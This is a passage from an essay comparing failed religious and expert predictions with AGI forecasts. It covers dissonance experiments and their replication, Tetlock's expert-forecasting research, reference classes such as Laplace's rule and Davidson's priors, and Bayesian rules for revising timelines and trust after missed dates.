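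The experimenter then told some of the students that the next participant was waiting, but the assistant who normally told people how enjoyable the tasks were couldn't come in. He asked them to fill in, offering some of them $1 and others $20, which is more than $200 in today's money. The "next participant" worked for the researchers, and she objected that a friend had found the experiment boring. Most students assured her that it was very interesting. Finally, an interviewer who didn't know how much anyone had been offered asked each student to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable).

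Students in a control group, who had told no lie, gave an average rating of −0.45. Those paid $20 gave −0.05, which was not significantly different from the control group, and those paid $1 gave +1.35. Festinger's theory predicted that the smaller payment would lead to higher ratings, because $20 was enough to explain why a student had lied. Students paid $1 had little excuse, so they could feel better by deciding that they had enjoyed the pegs.

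Each group had only 20 students after Festinger and Carlsmith discarded the data from 11 others, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Two of the seven had told the woman that the experiment was really boring and that they had been hired to call it fun. Another had demanded her phone number so that he could explain everything later. These students probably hadn't come to enjoy the task. If all seven had felt the same as the control group, including them would have lowered the $1 group's average to about 0.9, which would probably have weakened the result but not eliminated it.

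### The replication

Later researchers mostly varied participants' freedom to refuse instead of their payment. Someone who chooses to argue against their own opinion should feel more dissonance than someone who was told to, and should change their mind more. In 1983 Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found a very large effect of this kind, but they had only ten students in each group.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated an improved version of that experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and included 3,822 in the main analysis. In most laboratories, two of the three groups spent up to five minutes writing arguments for higher tuition fees at their own university, supposedly for a committee considering an increase. The experimenter told one of these groups to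 start, and reminded the other that taking part was completely up to them. The third group was also free to refuse, but wrote about other policies the committee might look into.

The table gives the average results. The ratings run from 1 to 9, and the last column covers only the students who had also answered a survey at least a week earlier.

| Group | How free they felt to refuse | Support for the policy afterward | Change since the earlier survey |
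|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for the policy, told to | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about something else, free to refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The students reminded of their choice felt freer, but their opinions were no different. Writing the arguments had a small effect, moving students about half a point toward a policy that nearly all of them still disliked. The inconsistency between what they wrote and what they believed may have been enough to cause dissonance on its own. The students may also have persuaded themselves, since anyone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for a fee increase may come up with a good one. Festinger and Carlsmith argued against a similar explanation in 1959.

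The evidence from the students' feelings is mixed. Those who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than those who wrote about something else, as dissonance theory predicts. But among the students who were free to refuse, the most uncomfortable were the least favorable to the policy, the opposite of what one would expect if discomfort were driving the change. Vaidis and colleagues advise caution about this result because they did not design the study to test the role of emotion.

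Several psychologists objected to the study. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who later defended the theory when Kelly's paper came out, said that even the students who had been told to write felt moderately free, so both groups might have experienced dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied in *When Replication Fails* that in nine published studies the supposedly unfree group had felt even freer than these students, yet researchers had counted those studies as support for the theory. Other critics blamed the failed replication on the pandemic or the length of the essays. Sleegers and colleagues ask whether anybody would have mentioned the pandemic if the replication had succeeded. The preprint *Was this Registered Report pilot tested?* criticizes the team for reporting no pilot study, although the team had tested 15 possible essay topics beforehand.

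Sleegers and colleagues also collected about a hundred earlier experiments of the same type. Most had fewer than 25 people in each group, and none of the researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to try several analyses and report only the best one. This weakens the Harmon-Joneses' later argument that thousands of experiments support the theory, at least for this type of experiment. But Sleegers and colleagues agree that they haven't disproved the theory of cognitive dissonance. They tested one way of producing dissonance, and they did not repeat the version with $1 and $20.

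### Why a boring task is not a failed prophecy

In all these experiments, people say or write something they don't believe, and the researchers check whether their opinion moves toward it. The experiments don't disprove anything the participants believed. Dissonance researchers, including Vaidis and colleagues, treat the reaction to disproved beliefs as a separate application of the theory.

These studies met almost none of Festinger's five conditions for doubling down. The students had no deep conviction about spools, had given up little, and had no fellow believers to support them. Researchers asked them within minutes whether they had enjoyed a task or wanted higher fees, and no event could refute their answers. So the failure to replicate doesn't show that people stop believing after a predicted date passes, just as a successful replication wouldn't have shown that they continue.

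Because the replication failed, the laboratory work on dissonance theory now gives critics of AI forecasts less indirect support than it seemed to a few years ago.

Taken seriously, the 1959 result also has an awkward implication for these critics. An executive with a large stake in an AI company has an excellent outside reason to say that AGI is near, like the student with $20. The executive therefore needs to do less self-persuasion. Someone who left a good career for a poorly paid job in AI safety is more like the student with $1. If the theory is right, the most stubborn sincere belief should be among the people who profit least from it, whereas critics tend to be most suspicious of the people who profit most. (They may still be right to be suspicious of them, for reasons that have nothing to do with dissonance.)

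### Five dollars now or more after the end of the world

It is hard to tell from interviews how sure a believer is. *The economics of faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2016) instead used money to measure belief in Harold Camping's prediction for May 21, 2011, on the reasoning that a payment due after that date would be worthless to anyone certain that Camping was right.

Shortly before the date, they recruited 23 of Camping's followers and, for comparison, 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but have no date for it. Each person made a series of choices, for real money, between $5 immediately and a sum of up to $500 in four weeks.

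Nearly all of Camping's followers took $5 immediately, even when the alternative was $500 later. Most of the Adventists were willing to wait for a modestly larger sum, as people in such experiments usually are. People may take $5 now because they need cash or don't trust strangers to pay them next month, but there is no obvious reason why that should apply to Camping's followers and not to the Adventists.

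In purely financial terms, preferring $5 now to $500 later makes sense only if the chance of being able to use the later money is below about 1%. So the followers acted as if they were at least 99% sure of the prophecy. In the spirit of Pascal's wager, Augenblick and colleagues treat faith as something people want, and might want less of if it cost more. But these followers' choices hardly changed when the cost of acting on their belief rose from a few dollars to almost $500.

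The sample was small, and some of the followers may have had more doubts than their choices suggest. Taking the later money would have meant admitting doubt to a researcher and perhaps to God, and it might be reasonable to give up $500 to avoid that. Still, the followers apparently held beliefs as extreme as they sounded, and after this study it is hard to argue that such believers are insincere.

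The experiment doesn't show what happened to that belief afterward, because the participants made all their choices before May 21. Camping still expected the world to end on October 21, so the economists could have tested this by repeating the offer in early October. Followers who again took $5 over $500 would have changed the date without losing confidence, while those who now chose to wait would have lost some confidence, even if they told reporters otherwise.

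The method also shows how much more certain Camping's followers were than most AI forecasters. Critics sometimes ask why people who warn of an AI catastrophe still pay into a pension. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that a catastrophe will make money useless before the later payment arrives. The $500 is still worth $400 on average, so a sincere forecaster would take it, and would save for retirement too. Only someone about as certain as Camping's followers should turn it down.

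### Asking the experts again

The psychologist Philip Tetlock became interested in failed predictions by watching political advisers in the 1980s. According to a summary of his 2007 talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, liberals had been sure Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives had been sure the Soviet Union was permanent. When Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and the Soviet Union eventually collapsed, both sides produced bizarre explanations of how this fit what they had thought all along. Tetlock called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", because nobody learned anything, whatever happened.

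Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In one part of the project, he asked specialists on particular countries questions such as whether the Communist Party would still rule the Soviet Union in five years, or whether Quebec would leave Canada. Before the outcome was known, each expert also stated how confident they were in their general view of the situation, how likely the outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right.

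When the period ended, Tetlock asked the experts again how confident they were. He could compare their answers with the change required by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The required change depended on each expert's earlier answers. If an expert had said that an event was very unlikely on their theory and quite likely on the rival one, and the event happened, they had in effect already agreed to lose a good deal of confidence in their theory. Tetlock called these commitments reputational bets, and most of the experts who lost them were reluctant to lower their confidence.

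*Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, Tetlock's chapter on studies of this kind, examines how much experts who were wrong relied on what he called belief-system defenses, and how well these defenses preserved their beliefs. The table lists four of the main defenses, with an invented AI version of each.

| Defense | In politics | In AI |
|---|---|---|
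| I was nearly right | The hard-liners' coup of August 1991 almost saved the Soviet system | A laboratory was one breakthrough away when the year ended |
| Only the timing was off | Quebec will leave Canada, just not yet | AGI will arrive in 2031 instead of 2027 |
| An outside shock intervened | Nobody could have foreseen the crisis that changed everything | A war cut off the supply of advanced chips |
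| It was the right mistake to make | It was safer to overrate the Soviet threat than to underrate it | It is safer to warn about AI too early than too late |

Some experts also argued that the conditions attached to their forecast had never been met, or that politics is too unpredictable for anyone to be judged on predicting it. The second argument is hard to reconcile with having made a confident forecast.

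The excuses of Tetlock's experts partly overlap with those of religious groups. Miller's followers also concluded, in the spring of 1844, that only the timing was off, and blaming an outside force is one of Zygmunt's three adaptations. But the experts had no real equivalent of Hiram Edson's claim that the event had happened in heaven, presumably because everyone could see whether a predicted event, such as Quebec's secession from Canada, had happened.

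Tetlock mostly measured these defenses by asking experts how much they agreed with each one, so his findings are comparisons between groups of experts, not counts of how many used each defense. Experts whose forecasts had failed agreed with the defenses more than experts whose forecasts had come true. Among those who had been wrong, the experts who relied most on the defenses changed their minds least.

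### Foxes and hedgehogs

How much experts revised their views depended on their style of thinking, and hardly at all on whether they were on the left or the right. Tetlock called the two styles "hedgehog" and "fox", labels he borrowed from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere. Foxes know many small things, distrust grand theories and combine information that may conflict. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe "hedgehog" as shorthand for the style of thinking with the worst record in Tetlock's forecasting tournaments.

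According to Collins's summary of *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes lowered their confidence after a failed forecast by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' theorem required, and hedgehogs by about 19%. Suppose an expert was 70% confident in a theory and should have dropped to 45% after the forecast failed. A typical fox would have dropped to about 55% and a typical hedgehog to about 65%. Hedgehogs sometimes became more confident in the theory behind the failed forecast.

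That last reaction is doubling down in the strict sense, and it came from professionals rather than members of a flying saucer group. But it was not the usual response, even among hedgehogs. The typical expert revised in the right direction, but by too little. The popular picture of failed prophecy leaves this out, because it includes only believers who give up and believers who dig in. An AI forecaster who postpones a predicted date by one year when the evidence justified three has revised the forecast, but has still made the error that Tetlock found most often.

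Even the foxes revised their beliefs two-fifths less than their own earlier answers required. Nearly everybody seems to revise less than Bayes' rule requires, so we shouldn't conclude too much when a particular forecaster does.

The forecasters the public hears from most are probably not the ones who revise their views most. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, notes in its summary of the book that the media prefer decisive, flamboyant hedgehogs to foxes, who keep qualifying what they say. Newspaper quotations about AI are therefore likely to make both the field and its critics look more stubborn than they are. A hedgehog's one big idea could be that AI will soon improve itself explosively, or that language models will never really understand anything.

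Hedgehogs have defenders, including the economist John Cochrane. Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound that the book and a later symposium had already covered each of his arguments. Hedgehogs do have at least one advantage on a subject like AGI, because a person with one big theory will occasionally predict something extraordinary that more balanced people dismiss. AGI, if it arrives soon, will be that sort of event. But hedgehogs also make many extraordinary predictions that don't come true, and it is difficult to tell in advance which ones will.

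### Why political experts are the closer comparison

Most AI forecasters resemble Tetlock's experts more than Jensen's followers in their fallout shelters. They give probabilities, and they base their forecasts on a theory of how the world works, which could survive one miss or be badly damaged by it. Unlike a prophecy of a flood, their forecasts also tend to fail only in part, as with the mixed results for the first year of *AI 2027*.

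Economists and machine learning professors also resemble political analysts in how much they have invested in their forecasts. An analyst who gets the Soviet Union wrong loses some reputation but keeps their job, and roughly the same is true of an economist or professor who misjudges AI. Members of the religious groups had invested more, having sold their possessions or broken with their families, and for many of them the group was most of their social life.

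Some people in the field, though, have changed careers because they expect AGI soon, and live and work mainly with others who agree. They have more at stake than Tetlock's experts did, and they better fit Festinger's conditions of sacrifice and social support. If the religious cases are relevant to AI at all, they are probably relevant to this group.

The stakes also differ in other ways. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a longer review, points out that the experts likely made many of their judgments without much thought and faced no public shaming for being wrong. Well-known AI forecasters publish under their own names, sometimes with the model behind their numbers. Publicity might make them more careful, since others can check their work, or more defensive, since retreating in public is more embarrassing. Tetlock's figures don't show which effect is stronger, so we can't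 assume that AI forecasters will fall short by the same 41% or 81%.

Many AGI forecasters have read Tetlock, which gives them one clear advantage over the political experts of the 1980s. A forecaster who knows his list of the defenses experts use to excuse failed predictions should find it a little harder to use them without embarrassment. But knowing about a bias does not reliably cure it, and a clever person can also use the list to accuse everyone else.

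### A defense can also be true

In October 1995, Quebec's separatists lost a vote on whether to seek independence by 50.6% to 49.4%. An expert who had expected Quebec to leave could correctly say afterward that it had nearly happened, since a swing of less than one voter in a hundred would have reversed the result. Tetlock's calculation counted only whether the event happened, so by that measure the expert should have lost as much confidence after this vote as after a landslide. Someone who revised less than Bayes' theorem seemed to require may have known something that the calculation left out.

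The same is true of the other defenses. Wars and financial crises do cause some forecasts to fail, and some events are only late. Even the right-mistake defense can be sensible, since a precaution can be worth taking even if it turns out to be unnecessary. But it defends the decision to warn people, not the probability. A forecaster who privately thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster and announces 40% to be on the safe side may have made a wise choice about publicity, but has published a bad forecast.

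So we can't dismiss an explanation just because it appears on Tetlock's list. His strongest evidence that experts were protecting their beliefs is that they used the defenses unevenly. If the Quebec vote showed that experts who expected separation were almost right, it also showed that those who expected Canada to hold together were almost wrong and should have become a little less confident. Experts who had been right rarely reasoned this way. A paper Tetlock published in 1998 is subtitled "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right". Sleegers and colleagues relied on the same idea when they asked their critics whether a successful replication would have prompted the same complaints.

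This gives a fairly practical way to judge an AI forecaster's excuse. If 2027 passes without AGI and a forecaster blames a shortage of chips, we can check whether there was a shortage, whether the forecaster had said beforehand that one would cause delay, and whether they would have accepted the same excuse from a skeptic. We can also check whether the shortage was large enough to explain the error, since one that delayed the industry by six months can't explain a forecast that is wrong by five years.

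The defense "only the timing was off" is harder to check because it can remain plausible for a long time. It is most believable when the earlier steps in the forecast have happened in the predicted order, but more slowly. The forecaster should then be able to say how much more slowly, and what that implies for the remaining steps. Someone who repeats the defense after a second and a third missed date, without losing any confidence in the method, is using it as Neal Chase did.

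## What failed predictions imply under the rules of probability

Tetlock used Bayes' theorem to calculate how much his experts should have changed their minds, and found that they had changed them too little. Anyone can do similar calculations for predictions about AI to help answer two questions that critics often treat as one: how much other people's failed predictions should lower the probability we assign to AGI coming, and how much forecasters should revise their own views when a date they predicted passes without AGI.

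### The zero percent success rate

In 2010 the LessWrong user "taw" argued that the site's readers could dismiss the singularity without studying any arguments about computers. Taw put it in the reference class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and gave that class a success rate of 0%. Ryan Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, made a similar argument to effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can and often support work on AI safety. He imagines a man who announces that God is coming, perhaps in 20 years and perhaps in 200, and that we will have heaven on earth if we prepare and die if we don't. Briggs thinks most arguments for spending heavily on AI safety have this form. People have made many such claims and all have been wrong, so he gives the arguments almost no weight.

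Forecasters call this taking the outside view. They look up how similar cases turned out instead of studying the details of the case at hand. This works very well for some purposes. Yudkowsky's reply to taw, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When researchers asked about similar work in the past, the students said they had finished it one day before the deadline. That answer would have been a much better prediction than the one based on their plans.

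Even if we accept taw's class, the estimate shouldn't be zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that if every possible success rate seems equally likely at the start, then after n failures and no successes, the next attempt has a 1 in n + 2 chance of success. For the 200 or so failed dates on Wikipedia's list of predicted apocalypses, that comes to 1 in 202, or about 0.5%.

That figure assumes each date was a separate test. But William Miller, the Jehovah's Witnesses and Neal Chase all calculated from the same Bible, and someone who replied to Briggs asked how many independent messianic claims there have been. If the 200 dates represent only ten independent ideas, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1 in 12, or about 8%. Neither number is a sound basis for a bet, because the rule gives ideas with a short record far too high a chance of success. Still, anyone who quotes a success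 rate has to decide what counts as one attempt, and that decision can change the result sixteenfold.

A base rate is also only the starting point for an estimate. Suppose we start with a probability of 1 in 202, then find evidence that is 100 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The probability rises to about 33%. The failed prophecies are therefore a good reason to demand strong evidence for AGI, but they don't justify ignoring such evidence. Briggs accepts that some people have more specific evidence that persuades them.

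### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky objects more to the choice of class than to the arithmetic. The economist Robin Hanson, who has debated him about AI for years, put the same future event in a class with the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Growth became much faster after each one. The number of human hunters doubled about every 230,000 years and the number of farmers about every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Extrapolating from this, Hanson suggested that the next economy could double every week or two.

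Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis". If he had to choose a class, he would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and with the point at which human design began to compete with evolution, and conclude that anyone who expects business as usual will look foolish. Depending on which of the three classes we use, we should expect nothing to happen, the economy to accelerate enormously, or something even stranger. We will learn which class was right only after the outcome, too late to use it for forecasting.

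Yudkowsky and Hanson had already argued about this on a mailing list in 2005. Hanson proposed collecting predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and counting how many came true. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) replied that Hanson had a pretty good idea of what he would find when he picked that class, and asked why he didn't use predictions made by people whose names end in N. Yudkowsky held that the outside view works when the class is obvious and someone has already collected the data, as with students and their essays.

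In the comments on the 2010 post, Hanson denied that he had ever tried to end the discussion and pointed out that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's specific arguments. He thinks all forecasts rely on some abstraction, and that people should ask how well grounded each abstraction is, including the ones Yudkowsky prefers, "intelligence" and "self-improving". Hanson wanted to see the track record of others who had used them. This seems fair, since Paul Ehrlich also reasoned from causes, and a reader in 1968 would have made a better forecast by crudely extrapolating harvests.

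Yudkowsky's standard also counts against forecasts from his own side. In 2005 he wrote that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive, and that anyone who tries to put a number on the date is "plain... screwed". If he is right, we can learn very little from taw's 0%, or from a forecaster's median of 2030 unless it has better support than a comparison with the past.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, complained in *Taboo "Outside View"* that people had stretched the term "outside view" to cover almost anything. He had heard them use it for expert surveys, trend lines, gut feelings and the reaction that AI sounds like "doomsday cult material". He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved an actual reference class, and suggested that people drop the term and name the method they were using. One reviewer found the distinction between methods useful but thought a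 permanent ban on the term went too far. Kokotajlo agreed that a milder version of his proposal was sensible but stood by the original.

His advice separates a reference class from an analogy, which may rest on one or two only loosely similar cases. Most comparisons between AI forecasters and Dorothy Martin's group are analogies in this sense, as are most of the historical examples that people use against AI safety. In *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attacks an especially weak example, the argument that AI will be fine because people once worried about coffee and coffee turned out to be fine. He answers that people worried too little about tobacco and leaded gasoline. To draw a conclusion from such examples, one would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubts that anyone has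 done the count.

Alexander admits that his own side does the same thing. The AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. As evidence about superintelligence, this is about as good as the coffee. (The coffee example isn't even a clean false alarm, since kings feared that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and to some extent they did.)

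### Classes with data

Some people have tried to choose a class of predictions without knowing how they turned out, then count how many came true. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted technology predictions by people who hadn't become famous for being right. For *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), he had a research group grade predictions from the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, most of which looked at least 30 years ahead. About half of Asimov's and Clarke's predictions came true, and about 35% of Heinlein's.

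Karnofsky concedes that nobody knows what a good score would be, because it depends on how hard the predictions were. Heinlein, for example, got credit for predicting that there would be no time travel. But the result is well above 0%. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal survey of old predictions, suggests that futurists have usually been right about what would become feasible and too optimistic about when. If AGI forecasts belong in this class, we should expect AGI to arrive, but later than forecast.

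The most careful attempt is Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), also for Open Philanthropy. As Epoch AI explains, the model assumes we know almost nothing about AI except how long people have tried to build it. Davidson starts the clock in 1956, when AI research became a field, and gives AGI some chance of arriving in the first year. Each year without AGI lowers the chance for the next year. If the chance was 1 in 300 at the start, it was 1 in 364 after the 64 years without AGI up to 2020.

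Laplace's rule, the version that starts with a chance of 1 in 2, gives a 20% probability of AGI by 2036. Davidson thinks that starting chance is much too high, since nobody in 1956 should have expected a 1 in 2 chance of AGI within a year. He uses four reference classes to choose a better one. The last column of the table shows what his formula gives for each.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
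|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1 in 300 (cautious) to 1 in 50 (optimistic) | 4% to 12% |
| Technologies that transform work and society | At most 1 in 130 | At most 8% |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | About 6% |
| Other transformative technologies that scientists were working on in 2020 | At most 1 in 100 | At most 9% |

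Davidson considers all four arguments weak. His estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If each increase in computing power counts, instead of each year, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 15%, because computing power was growing fast. Averaging over several versions, he arrives at 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do, so these figures are a starting point from 2020, not a forecast for today.

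His most useful finding is that 64 years of failure to build AGI only lowered its yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Critics complain that researchers have been promising AGI since the 1950s, but the long wait is weak evidence because it is hardly surprising for something that was always unlikely in any given year. Someone who in 2020 gave AGI much less than a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 must have had another reason, such as having believed from the start that it would take centuries.

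### Why no survivor can see a correct prediction of extinction

Any record of human extinction predictions will show a 0% success rate, however reliable the prophets were, because nobody would be alive to record a success.

Imagine a thousand inhabited planets. On half of them the risk of extinction is 1% a century, and on the other half it is 10%. After ten centuries, people survive on about 452 of the safer planets and 174 of the more dangerous ones. Historians on all 626 find that every prediction of extinction so far has failed. The record is identical on both kinds of planet, so the historians can't use it to tell which kind they live on.

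People on a surviving planet may have some evidence that it is safe, since most surviving planets are, although philosophers disagree about whether people can reason this way from their own existence. Failed predictions add nothing to that evidence, so historians on a planet with 200 failed prophecies of extinction know no more about the risk than historians on a planet with none. Past survival is also weak evidence about a new danger, such as a machine more capable than its makers.

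This argument excuses fewer failures than AI pessimists might like. Most of the famous prophecies would have left witnesses if they had come true. Martin's followers expected to watch the flood from a flying saucer, and billions of people would have survived Ehrlich's famines. Catastrophes that kill many people but not everyone do sometimes happen, such as the Black Death and the Second World War, which Alexander mentions. Most importantly, the argument doesn't excuse a missed AGI date. People could easily be alive to see AGI arrive, so its absence counts against the forecast in the normal way.

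### How far the date should move

Let F(t) be the probability a forecaster gave to AGI arriving by date t. If t passes without AGI, removing the lost years and scaling up the rest gives a new probability that AGI arrives by some later date m:

(F(m) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

The new median is the date at which this equals one half, so

F(m) = (1 + F(t)) / 2

Suppose a forecaster gave a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. If the year ends without AGI, the forecaster's new median is the date by which they had originally given a 70% chance, halfway between 40% and 100%. A forecaster who had given 90% has to move their median to the old 95th percentile.

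How many years this takes depends on the shape of the forecast. The table compares two invented forecasters who both start 2027 with a median at the beginning of 2032. One gives AGI a constant chance of about 13% a year. The other is sure AGI will arrive within ten years and considers each year equally likely.

| No AGI by the start of | Median with a constant yearly chance | Median with equal chances over ten years |
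|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2032 | 2032 |
| 2029 | 2034 | 2033 |
| 2031 | 2036 | 2034 |
| 2033 | 2038 | 2035 |
| 2035 | 2040 | 2036 |

Suppose a forecaster's median date for AGI is five years away. If the forecaster gives AGI the same chance of arriving each year until it does, the median moves one year later for every year without AGI, because the time already waited doesn't change how much longer the forecaster expects to wait. If the forecaster instead spreads the probability evenly over the ten years ending in 2036, the median moves half a year later for every year without AGI, and the forecast is wrong if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2036.

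Under Laplace's rule, the median date for AGI moves two years later for every year that passes without it. After n years of failure, the chance of no AGI in the next k years is (n + 1) / (n + 1 + k), which falls to one half when k is n + 1. At the end of 2020, after 64 years, the median was therefore 65 years away, in 2085. A year later it was 66 years away, in 2087. A date that keeps moving away doesn't prove bad faith, because this happens even when the forecaster follows the rule exactly and conceals nothing.

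A forecaster can also grow more hopeful about next year while growing less hopeful overall. In a puzzle from Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes*, a lost document has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. After n drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that it is in the desk is (8 − n) / (10 − n). This chance falls from 80% to 33% when one drawer is left, while the chance that the document is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 33%. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) applies the same reasoning to waiting for a bus. Most people find this reasoning counterintuitive.

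After several years without AGI, an honest forecaster could think it more likely to arrive next year than it was to arrive last year, yet less likely to arrive this decade than they first thought. A critic might see this as an excuse.

Even refusing to give up can be rational under some assumptions. In many economic models of innovation, a project is either good or bad, and every period without success makes the investor more pessimistic. In the model in *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024), a searcher who follows Bayes' theorem becomes more optimistic about the remaining projects after each failure and never willingly abandons the search. AI forecasters can't simply assume that the second model applies to them. They should say which assumption they are making before the predicted date passes, because anyone can find a suitable one afterward.

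### How much trust a miss should cost

So far the forecaster has kept the same forecast and only removed the years that have passed. A reader also has to decide whether to keep trusting the forecaster. Under the rules of probability, the reader multiplies their trust in each forecaster by the probability that forecaster gave to what happened, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose we trust two forecasters equally, and one gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by a certain date while the other gives it 10%. The first has then given a 10% chance to the date passing without AGI, and the second has given it 90%. If the date does pass without AGI, the first forecaster's share of our trust falls to 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%. If the first forecaster had said 40% instead of 90%, that share would be 60 / (60 + 90), or 40%. The table also shows the shares after three misses in a row, if each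 forecaster repeats their original chance for each new period, and the shares if AGI arrives by the first date.

| Chance the bolder forecaster gave (the rival always gave 10%) | Trust left after one miss | After three misses | If AGI arrives on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 40% | 40% | 23% | 80% |
| 20% | 47% | 41% | 67% |

Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by a certain date, a rival gives it 10%, and a reader initially trusts them equally. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the reader's trust in the first forecaster should fall only from 50% to 40%, so a critic who treats the miss as a humiliation is overreacting. If AGI does arrive, trust in the rival should fall further, from 50% to 20%.

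Alexander uses this rule in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* to defend people whose warnings haven't come true yet. In his example, a doctor tells a patient not to take 100 mg of an experimental drug because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine, then ignores the same warning at 250 mg and at 500 mg. The patient now thinks the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor said only that each dose might be fatal, so each safe dose should reduce the warning's credibility only slightly. If two theories start out equally likely, and one gives a 2% chance of disaster at each step while the other gives 0%, three safe steps lower the probability of the first theory only from 50% to 48.5%.

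He contrasts the doctor with "Penny Panic", who announces before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. If she gives this a 98% chance each time, she should lose her credibility after a few Republican terms in which democracy survives. There is also no reason to think the danger grows with every election, whereas a drug becomes toxic at some dose, so the risk rises as the dose increases.

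Alexander compares AI to the drug because he thinks it would be surprising if AI never became dangerous. Many of his opponents would dispute that, so the analogy won't persuade them. He is also defending warnings that "it might be now", whereas a prediction that AGI would almost certainly arrive by 2027 is much more like Penny's claim.

### Can probabilities ever be wrong?

Some critics object that this reasoning excuses forecasters too easily. Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2033 can say in 2034 that the other 40% happened, but would have said the forecast was right if AGI had come. The critics have a point about single forecasts, since no outcome can refute a 60% probability and a miss can only somewhat reduce trust in the forecaster.

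Misses are harder to blame on bad luck over many forecasts. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of 20 unrelated events, about 16 should happen. If only eight do, either the forecaster was badly wrong or had bad luck that occurs about once in ten thousand times. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a 90% forecast scores 0.81, a 40% forecast scores 0.16 and a 10% forecast scores 0.01. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25, and a forecaster who knows anything can do better than that.

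AGI makes this harder, since it will arrive at most once. Ten forecasts about AI in 2027 aren't ten independent tests either, since most of them will probably fail together if progress slows. A forecaster with a good record on elections might also have no special insight into AI.

This is why graded intermediate predictions matter. They provide many results before the final date, and the trust rule applies to each one. If one forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI will pass a certain test by June and another gives 30%, the test result will shift trust toward one of them, whatever happens with AGI. Intermediate results can also change the expected date of AGI. If the milestones in a four-year forecast are arriving at half the expected speed, the simplest correction is to expect eight years.

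*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, lowered the probability that AI research would be fully automated by early dates, because the unusually fast progress that had seemed quite plausible for 2025 didn't happen. The post also argues that steady progress had made it safer to extrapolate the trend in the length of tasks AI can do, which could raise the chance of automation by 2033. It concludes that the absence of unusually fast progress mattered more, a judgment readers can check against later events.

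Forecasts without dates or numbers, such as "AGI is coming soon" or "AGI is nowhere near", can't be given a Brier score. The objection that forecasters can escape being proven wrong applies much better to people who make these forecasts than to people who publish probabilities.

### What counts as doubling down

These rules give a fairly precise test for doubling down. If a date passes without AGI and there is no other news, the probability that AGI arrives by any fixed later date has to fall. The forecaster in the table at the start gave 20% by the end of 2027 and 62% by the end of 2032. If 2027 ends without AGI, the 2032 figure should fall to 52.5%, and keeping it at 62% or raising it would be doubling down. The probability for 2028 alone rises from 13% to 16%, so the forecaster can say that AGI in the next year now looks more likely without doubling down.

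Only new evidence would justify going back from 52.5% to 62%, and it would have to be about one and a half times as likely if AGI is coming by 2032 as if it isn't. That isn't a lot, and a surprisingly capable new model might be enough. But the forecaster has to say what the evidence is, and should have been willing to lower the figure by a similar amount if the model had disappointed.

A preacher can pass this test without ever considering that his method might be wrong. Suppose he always gives the world a 90% chance of ending within the next year. He then gives it a 99% chance of ending within two years. If the first year passes uneventfully, his probability for that same date falls to 90%, as the formula requires. He can reschedule the end every January without breaking the rule.

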